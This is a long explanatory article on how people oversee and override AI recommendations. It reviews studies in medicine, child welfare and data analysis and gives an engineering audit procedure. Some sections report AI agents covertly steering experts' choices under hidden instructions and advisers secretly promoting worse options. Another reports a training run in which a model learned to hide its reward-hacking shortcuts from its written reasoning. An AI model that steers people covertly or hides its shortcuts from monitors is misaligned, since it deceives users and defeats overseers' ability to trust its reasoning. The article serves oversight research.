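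The tool flagged the highest-risk cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

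The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could check the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers trained after its arrival might be less able to notice its mistakes.

The correct score in this study is only the model's estimate with the right inputs, so it may be wrong about a particular child. Many of the errors were small. Workers adjusted much less for scores that were too high, except in the top range, and the fault did not occur at random. Still, the study shows that experienced people with access to the original records can depart from a faulty score in the right direction without being told about the fault.

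In cancer care, the missing facts are often about the patient. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of AI in the work of tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. It found that AI systems agreed with conventional boards in 62% to 76% of cases. In one study of 179 people with stage II colon cancer, the AI and the board agreed 91% of the time on whether to give further treatment, but only 70% when there were three options. The AI tended to recommend more treatment than the board, and agreement was lower for patients aged 70 or over.

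Liu and colleagues describe boards overruling the AI's advice, even though it followed the guidelines, because the patient had other illnesses, had reacted badly to an earlier treatment or did not want the one proposed. These are good reasons to depart from the advice, but nobody had given the AI those facts, and a hospital could reduce the need for such overrides by giving it a fuller record. The studies measured agreement, not survival or side effects, so they cannot show how often the boards were right. Some were also retrospective, comparing the AI's advice with decisions a board had already made, so the disagreements they found were not strictly overrides.

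### When both see the same evidence

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 clinicians who had almost no private information. They classified 100 images of the ear as showing one of two diseases or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with an AI's answer beside each one. The AI was right on 95 of them, but it gave no reasons and no measure of its confidence.

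In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians then accepted the AI's answer 395 times and were right in 379 of those cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 33. Their final diagnosis was right in 412 of the 499 disagreements, or 83%.

The clinicians would have done better by always following the AI, which was right in between 434 and 450 of the 499 disagreements. The paper does not report this range, but it can be calculated from the paper's totals. The AI was wrong on 5 images, and 13 clinicians read each one, making 65 wrong answers. If all 65 were among the disagreements, the AI was right in 434. At least 49 must have been, because clinicians wrongly accepted the AI's answer in 16 cases and rightly rejected it in 33, so the AI was right in at most 450. The same calculation works for each group of clinicians.

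| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Right in the end | Right if they had always followed the AI (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 otology professors | 76 | 59 | 61 to 63 |
| 5 senior residents | 187 | 166 | 162 to 168 |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 187 | 211 to 219 |
| All 13 | 499 | 412 | 434 to 450 |

Most of the loss came from the junior residents, who were right only 8 of the 48 times they rejected the AI's answer. The professors and senior residents did about as well as they would have by always following it. All three groups' diagnoses improved greatly after they saw the AI's answer. In the 499 disagreements, a clinician's first diagnosis could be right only where the AI was wrong, so clinicians who never changed their minds would have been right at most 65 times.

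Several features of the study favoured the AI. Two ear specialists labelled every image, and the researchers discarded any on which the two disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The same process produced the AI's training data, so the test partly measured how well the AI had learned to match those two specialists. The clinicians saw one still image, without the patient's history or an examination, so they lacked the kind of information that had helped the tumour boards. All 65 of the AI's errors came from five images, so another difficult image could have added 13 more errors.

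Every clinician worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory. Clinicians also changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 46 readings, a clinician changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, and in 33 of those the AI had also given the right diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency between one reading and the next.

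Over all 1,300 readings, the clinicians were right 64% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 95% of the time. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. People can still do much better with an AI than without it, as the clinicians in the ear study did, even when they do worse than the AI alone.

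Results also varied by task. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, combinations of people and AI are more likely to succeed when people are already better than the AI, or when the task is to create something. The experiments predate nearly all the AI systems now in use. AI has since overtaken people at many tasks, which would tend to make it harder for a combination to beat the AI alone.

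People and AI can still do better together if each answers separately and someone combines the answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled separate diagnoses of written cases, more than 40,000 in total. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes. An overseer who sees the AI's answer before deciding may lose some of this benefit by accepting it too easily or rejecting it when it is right.

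### Why an override rate shows so little

Organisations often track how frequently staff override a system because the number is easy to collect. New York City's pretrial assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that judges followed those recommendations only about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones. According to the article, the overrides led to unnecessary detention. The override rates alone cannot show this, because they would be the same if all those defendants had been dangerous. In the bail study, the judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as the judges who did worse.

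A falling override rate is also hard to interpret. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports reducing the override rate for a language model's heart diagnoses from 87.6% to 33.3%, and treats the drop as a sign of greater acceptance by clinicians. In the study, a formula, not a clinician, determined each override. It scored each diagnosis on its length, its similarity to the diagnosis on record and the model's stated confidence, and counted an override if the total fell below a cut-off. The researchers adjusted the formula during the study, and they could have brought the rate to zero by lowering the cut-off, without improving any diagnosis.

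The migration example shows that the same override rate can lead to very different outcomes. In the earlier calculation, the AI objected to 135 of every 1,000 plans, and 40 of those 135 had a serious flaw. Suppose the engineers override 45 of the objections, or one in three. As before, running a flawed plan is 20 units worse than dropping it, and running a sound plan is 1 unit better.

| How the engineers choose their 45 overrides | Flawed plans they run | Sound plans they run | Result compared with following every objection |
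|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 13 | about 32 | about 228 units worse |
| With some skill | 5 | 40 | 60 units worse |
| With great skill | 2 | 43 | 3 units better |
| Perfectly | 0 | 45 | 45 units better |

The override rate is 33% in every row. In the second row, the engineers are clearly better than chance at spotting false alarms, but the company would still save money by not letting them override. At these costs, their overrides are worthwhile only if no more than 2 of the 45 plans are flawed.

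### How to audit overrides

A company can find out which row it is in, but it has to start keeping records before the disputes arise. For each plan, it should log:

- what the engineer would have decided before seeing the AI's recommendation
- what the AI recommended
- what the engineer decided in the end
- the reason for any override, in enough detail for someone else to check
- what happened afterwards.

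The first entry is the easiest to leave out. Without it, the company cannot distinguish engineers the AI persuaded from those who already agreed with it. Asking for it may also make the engineers' judgment more independent. Having engineers review a few plans twice without AI also helps, since the ear study found that people sometimes change their answers even without AI advice.

The company should then score only the cases in which the engineer's first view differed from the AI's recommendation. When the two agree, there is nothing to override, and counting easy cases can make the engineer's judgment look better than it is. In the ear study, the clinicians' final diagnoses were right 90% of the time overall, but only 83% of the time when they had first disagreed with the AI.

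The engineers' results in these cases need to be compared with those of always following the AI, always keeping the engineer's first view, and overriding the same number of times at random. In the example, a random choice of 45 would rarely include fewer than eight flawed plans, so engineers who ran only five would have shown skill. The company should also count the cost of each mistake, as the table does, because an engineer can be right in most disagreements and still lose money overall through a few expensive mistakes.

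The company will not see outcomes for the plans that engineers drop. If a rota assigns plans to engineers for review, the company can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. It could also give a random sample of dropped plans to an expert who does not know who objected to them. The expert may be wrong too, but the company would have some evidence where it otherwise has none.

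Where mistakes do little harm, an experiment gives a more direct answer. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profit at a car parts retailer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure how managers' overrides affected commercial performance at Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms price most products. A retailer can tolerate some wrong prices for a while, but a bank would not run a migration it believed to be flawed just to see what happened.

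A company can instead plant errors by adding practice plans to the engineers' queue and withdrawing them before anyone runs them. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind. Some practice plans should contain a serious flaw that the AI appears to have missed, and others should be sound plans to which the AI appears to object. The company knows the right answer in advance, so it can score the engineer's decision whether or not the engineer overrides the AI. The engineers should know that the company does this, but not which plans are tests.

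Planted flaws also give an estimate of review sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer finds a flaw when there is one. If engineers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, the estimate is 60%, although with so few tests the true figure could easily be from about 36% to 81%. The estimate may be too high if the planted flaws are more obvious than real ones.

Small numbers also make it hard to evaluate individuals. Every judge in the bail study had at least 100 cases, yet Angelova and colleagues found most of their estimates too imprecise to rate particular judges reliably. An engineer who overrides an AI five times a year has too few overrides for a meaningful score. The company can learn more by pooling the whole team's overrides and grouping them by the reason given, such as a fact the AI lacked or a general doubt.

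## Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent of the AI

An audit of overrides starts from what the engineer would have decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. Making reviewers record that judgment first is called cognitive forcing. It clearly produces better records, but trials have found mixed results on whether it improves decisions. There is stronger evidence that people who see an AI's answer before forming their own often repeat it, which is the problem cognitive forcing is meant to address.

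### What a second opinion adds

In the earlier example, the AI objected to 135 plans, and 40 of them (about 30%) had a serious flaw. Suppose the company asks a second engineer to review all 135. Without seeing the AI's answer, this engineer finds 60% of serious flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of sound plans. An engineer who sees the objection first may sometimes just adopt it.

| How often the engineer copies the AI | Plans in which both report a flaw | Chance of a flaw when both report one |
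|---|---|---|
| Never | 34 | 72% |
| Half the time | 84 | 38% |
| Always | 135 | 30% |

The more often the engineer copies the AI's recommendation, the more often the two agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the recommendation is right. An engineer who always copies the AI adds nothing to the review, however skilled.

An engineer's disagreement with the AI is just as informative if the engineer sometimes copies the AI's verdict. When the engineer finds no flaw in a plan the AI objected to, the chance of a flaw falls to about 16%, whether the engineer never copies the AI or copies it half the time. But the engineer who copies half the time disagrees only half as often.

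Copying also lets through flaws that the AI missed. The AI raised no objection to ten flawed plans among the original 1,000. An engineer would catch about six of these when working alone, but three when copying the AI's approval half the time.

These figures assume that the engineer's own errors are independent of the AI's, which keeping their answers separate does not guarantee.

### Anthropic's trial with expert analysts

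Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that companies often assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin published in October 2026, tested that assumption on 50 professionals who analyse cause and effect in data. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

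The analysts had to make four choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' results directly, with adjustments, or compare how they changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

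For each of the four choices, and for the final recommendation, an expert could defend either option, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

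The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The agent's preferences were random, so without any influence the figure would have been about 50%. With an ordinary agent, that much agreement might only mean that both had good judgment.

Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But KIberblick reports that on 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

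The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The coin flip for that decision shifted it by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Similarly, an AI that helps an engineer decide which risks to count and how to weigh an hour of downtime could affect whether a migration goes ahead, even if the AI never objects to the migration.

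Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had chosen, and just over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents existed. Researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices, and the prices influenced both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it. A company therefore can't learn much about an AI's influence by asking reviewers whether it influenced them.

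The analysts had not necessarily made mistakes, since these choices had no right answers and the agent may have persuaded some of them with a good argument. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not separate those analysts from the ones who simply went along with the agent.

Working with the agent also seemed to help. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% with it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The group without the agent was small and self-selected, so its members may have differed in skill or effort. Still, the gap is large, and a company that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might well get worse analyses.

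The company loses the second opinion. If two analysts each follow their agents 86% of the time and never talk to each other, they will agree on about 76% of choices where both agents favour the same option, and about 24% where the agents favour opposite options. A manager who treats the analysts' agreement as confirmation is mostly learning whether their agents had the same preferences. The agents often would, since an agent with no instructions to take a side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

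The trial has several limits. The agent was told to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The trial used only one task and synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience, although IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

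Expertise may help more when the work can be clearly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less. Checking for errors can help an expert find an invalid calculation, but it won't reveal that the agent chose between two valid methods.

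### Doctors and a failing AI

The heart-sound trial did have right answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

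Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half followed the simplest form of cognitive forcing, in which they listened, gave an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, judging by the first answers that half the participants recorded. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse.

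After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so anyone whose first answer was correct disagreed with it, and switching to its answer made them wrong.

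The trial doesn't clearly show that giving an answer first does harm. Each group had 24 people, and each person's score in the last block came from ten recordings. The gap between the groups in that block was about 1.7 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, so chance could have produced it. Over all four blocks, the groups' accuracy hardly differed (p = 0.716), although it changed differently from block to block (p = 0.037).

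### Earlier evidence for cognitive forcing

Much of the case for cognitive forcing comes from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the answers of 199 online workers. The workers were shown pictures of meals and asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

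The paper uses "cognitive forcing" more broadly, for any design that makes people think before they accept advice. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. It combines the three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

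| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more bad advice partly because they became more likely to reject any advice, including good advice.

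When the AI was wrong, people also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. These designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. A company that makes everyone record a judgment first should therefore expect complaints, and perhaps little improvement from the staff who most need it.

### Why the two trials differ

The two trials conflict less than they first appear to. Neither found that cognitive forcing improved overall accuracy, and in both, people given wrong AI advice did worse than people with no AI. They disagree on whether cognitive forcing helps people resist wrong advice. Three differences between the trials might explain this.

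One difference between the two studies is how easy the AI's mistakes were to see. In the food experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it made a mistake, it left out the one with the most carbohydrate. Someone who had already noticed bread on the plate could see that it was missing from the list. In the heart-sound trial, the AI answered only "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who heard a murmur could listen again, but the AI gave no reason for its answer that the doctor could check.

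The advertised accuracy may matter as well. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and makes errors independently of the AI. The disagreement formula from earlier then gives these results:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 recordings | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (advertised) | 22 | 86% |
| 90% | 26 | 69% |
| 60% | 44 | 27% |
| 50% | 50 | 20% |
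| 0% | 80 | 0% |

A doctor who believed the 96% accuracy figure would have had good reason to defer to the AI in most disagreements, even after recording an answer first. But that figure was no longer true.

Confidence may also have played a part. Among participants who answered first, confidence in those answers fell even though their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues found that this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI did, and tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Neither trial varied the advertised accuracy or how easy the errors were to see, so all three explanations remain guesses. A new trial could test one of them by telling half of the doctors the AI's true accuracy in each block.

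Another 2026 experiment gives reason to doubt that recording an opinion first protects people's judgment. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Those advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold, even though participants had already rated the options. Most participants still called the advisers helpful. Because everyone rated the options first, the experiment cannot show whether people would have shifted further without doing so.

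### Learning from results that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice a bad AI once they see what happens to their patients. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug's effect was actually the same in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

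In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' own decisions helped make the label look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them got the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the average physician left untreated only about three patients labelled highly sensitive.

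In the second experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered, with or without the drug. Physicians still treated 78% of the patients labelled more sensitive and 37% of those labelled less sensitive, and rated this useless drug at 68 and 47 for the two groups. The misleading pattern from the first experiment cannot explain these results. The less sensitive group even provided a fair comparison, with about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients on average.

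Vinas and colleagues point out that the disease and drug were invented, so physicians had no medical knowledge to check the label against, and following it may have been reasonable at first. The physicians also worked online, without patient histories, and the researchers relied on them to report their profession truthfully. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes.

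Engineers get even less feedback than these physicians, because a cancelled migration has no outcome to learn from. A company that expects its engineers to learn an AI's weaknesses from experience will probably have to arrange that experience, for example by having them run some low-risk plans that the AI objected to.

### Choices in designing a review

KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest agents could ask for a person's view before giving their own. Their trial only modestly supports this. Analysts who had already taken a side resisted a disagreeing agent 40% of the time, while analysts as a whole went against the agent's preference 14% of the time. But those who took a side early may have been surer of their views, and most of them still switched.

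Recording first judgments is still worthwhile because an organisation can learn from them. In the example with the 80% accurate doctor, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% raises disagreements from 26 to 44 per 100 recordings. A doctor with ten recordings would see about four disagreements instead of three and could easily overlook the difference. A hospital that logged a thousand first answers could hardly miss it, but would still need to investigate the cause, because harder cases or less experienced doctors could also increase disagreement. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions. They add that making doctors judge for themselves may help preserve their skills.

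The surest way to keep a judgment independent is to get it from someone who never sees the AI's answer. A second engineer could review the plan alone, and someone else could then compare that review with the AI's. Research on pooled medical diagnoses supports this, since groups of people and AI systems did well when each had answered separately. But this approach takes more staff time, and whoever compares the reviews may still favour the AI.

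The company could also hide which review came from the AI. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*, which suggests that the label alone can matter. Education experts graded the same student work with the same recommended grades, but some were led to believe the recommendations came from an AI and others from a person. Those who believed they were supervising an AI showed what the article calls an "equity gap" 22% larger than that of the other group. According to Parker, they tended to compensate when the AI seemed harsher than they would have been.

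A 22% increase could be a small change in actual grades, and the results from grading may not apply to engineering. Still, the graders moved away from the supposed AI's recommendations, while the doctors and analysts moved towards theirs, so a company cannot assume that its reviewers will err in only one direction. Hiding which review came from the AI also prevents an engineer from allowing for things the AI could not check, such as a backup on a machine it has no access to.

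When no one is available to work separately, the engineer can ask the AI for the best case on each side. Herdagdelen and colleagues also propose this, and it addresses their agent's one-sidedness, though they did not test it. It would probably help more with judgment calls than with factual mistakes, because an AI that has read the wrong draft of a plan will get both cases wrong. Reviewers should also know how accurate the AI has recently been on this kind of case. In the heart-sound trial, having an accuracy figure from validation may have been worse than having no figure at all.

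Few companies can review every decision separately. KIberblick reports that the researchers advise teams to choose which decisions need an independent judgment and to set aside time for it. A weekend migration of all the company's customer records would qualify. The second engineer would need the plan on Thursday, before anyone circulated the AI's objection, and enough time to read it carefully.

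## Reading and checking the AI's reasons

An engineer who has already recorded a judgment can read the AI's reasons with less risk of simply adopting them. A reason that the engineer can confirm may settle the disagreement, because it no longer matters which of them is usually right. But an AI can argue persuasively for a wrong objection, and reviewers often miss errors in an AI's work.

To find those errors, it is easier to break the objection into separate claims first and then check the ones that matter. Reading from top to bottom works poorly. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a model's written reasoning with mistakes in it. Some looked first at the plan, others at key assumptions, and others at places where the model repeated itself. Several complained that the text was too long, or that they couldn't tell which premises supported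 which conclusions.

### Working through an objection

Suppose the AI gives two reasons for objecting to the migration: there is no recent backup of the customer records, and a clean-up script deletes the discounts table, which Monday's billing run needs. The AI concludes that the risk to customers is too high.

The engineer starts by restating this as separate claims:

1. No backup from the past week exists.
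2. The clean-up script deletes the discounts table.
3. Monday's billing run reads that table.
4. Without the table, the run will charge customers full price.
5. The company should not accept this much risk.

The next step is to find the claim the objection depends on, by supposing each claim false in turn and seeing what is left. If there is a backup after all, the billing problem remains. But if the billing run does not read the discounts table, the second reason fails, because nobody needs the table. Claims 2, 3 and 4 form a chain, so the reason fails if any of them is false. If each were 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, all three would be true only 73% of the time. When reasons are separate, only one has to be right, so three unrelated reasons that each have a 30% chance of being right give a 66% chance that at least one is.

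Claim 2 is true, and checking it takes a minute because the script is part of the plan. Claim 3 deserves more time because the billing code is old, and the AI may have guessed from the table's name that billing uses it.

The engineer then checks the claims against evidence that the AI did not supply. The claim about the backup is wrong, because the engineer made one that morning. To confirm that the backup works, the engineer restores some records from it to a test machine and finds them complete. This mistake gives little reason to doubt the AI's other claims, since the AI could not have seen the backup. If the AI had misread the plan instead, the engineer would have more reason to doubt its other claims about the plan.

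To support its billing claim, the AI has quoted a line of code that reads the discounts table. The engineer finds the line in the company's own copy of the code and confirms that this version is in use. The AI could still be wrong, because old programs often contain code that never runs.

The engineer asks what the AI would expect to see if it were wrong. It answers that the database log for last month's billing run would show no reads of the discounts table. The engineer opens the log and finds thousands. A test run on a copy of the data without the table charges every discounted customer full price, which confirms claim 4. The engineer needs to get the AI's prediction before looking, and to read the log directly instead of asking the AI what is in it. If the AI cannot name anything that would count against its claim, the claim is probably too vague to check.

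Finally, the engineer asks whether the claim, if true, defeats the plan. It defeats the plan as written, because restoring the table from the backup would not recall thousands of wrong invoices. The company could still migrate this weekend if the engineer removed the discounts table from the script's deletion list, but that new plan would need its own review in case something else depends on the deletion. If the next billing run were three weeks away, the claim would still be true, but the company would have time to restore the table.

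The order matters because an engineer who checked only the backup, found the AI wrong and stopped there would have overridden a correct objection.

### Sound, faithful and complete

The procedure mostly tests whether the AI's reasoning is sound, meaning that its claims are true and its conclusion follows from them. Reasoning can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that works out how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope was launched by subtracting 1992 from 2025. The answer follows from the premise that the launch was in 1992, but the launch was actually in 1990.

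An AI's reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. This is separate from whether the reasoning is correct. An engineer who has confirmed that the script deletes a table that billing needs should act on that, whatever led the AI to object. Faithfulness matters more when the engineer cannot check a claim and has to rely on the AI's account, or when the company wants to know whether the AI would object to a similar plan next month.

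Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, often called reward hacking, are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the shortcuts themselves also increased by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

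This was a small run and not part of any released model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. An overseer who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that its behaviour was improving.

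Overseers may also have less reasoning to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The engineer cannot see inside the model but can test whether a stated reason influenced its answer. One way is to correct the script in a copy of the plan, add a note about the backup, and give the copy to the AI in a fresh session. If the AI still objects just as strongly, its original objection probably had another cause. Models can answer differently each time, so it is worth running both versions several times. The AI may also find a real new flaw, so the engineer should read any new reasons before concluding that the old ones were a pretext.

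Reasoning can also be sound and faithful but incomplete, for example if it correctly includes the risk of migrating but omits the fact that the old disks are failing. To find such gaps, the engineer has to ask what the AI did not look at, what it assumed, and what would go wrong if the company followed its advice. Three experiments at Microsoft suggest that reviewers find this difficult.

### What people miss in an agent's work

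*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. The agent produces a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, not counting those that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The aquarium task went worst, with 10 wrong answers out of 12.

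Many of the mistakes were small, but they changed the result. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. In the recipe task, the agent often failed to scroll down to a relevant part of the page. One participant believed a log that listed three items in the pizza order when the browser showed two. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but trusted it anyway.

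The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements, together with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They did different tasks with each design, which may explain some of the difference. But their explanations also suggest that the design mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that process easy to see but can hide a mistake within a step.

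For the third study, the researchers built a better display around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Checklist display |
|---|---|---|
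| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row is not in the paper, but it follows from the published averages. The new display did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in overall accuracy came from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary display. People caught errors faster with the checklist, though with so few participants this could be chance. They also became more confident when they were wrong.

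The way the display worked probably explains much of this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded that a requirement had been met, the display showed a green tick. The display made the agent's evidence easier to find but added no independent evidence. Participants tended to check whatever was easy to confirm, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

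The results may also have evened out because participants could use a browser with either display, and many did the task themselves. Few people would go to that trouble in ordinary work. An engineer who gets a neat checklist from an AI reviewer should treat each tick as another claim by the AI, and spend some of the time the checklist saves on checking what it leaves out.

### How an answer key misleads AI monitors

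Companies also use AI models to check other models' reasoning. Tests of these monitors often give them the right answer, which can make them look better at checking reasoning than they are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 237 solutions that three leading models wrote for 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. Physicists and AI models helped identify the first false step in each flawed solution.

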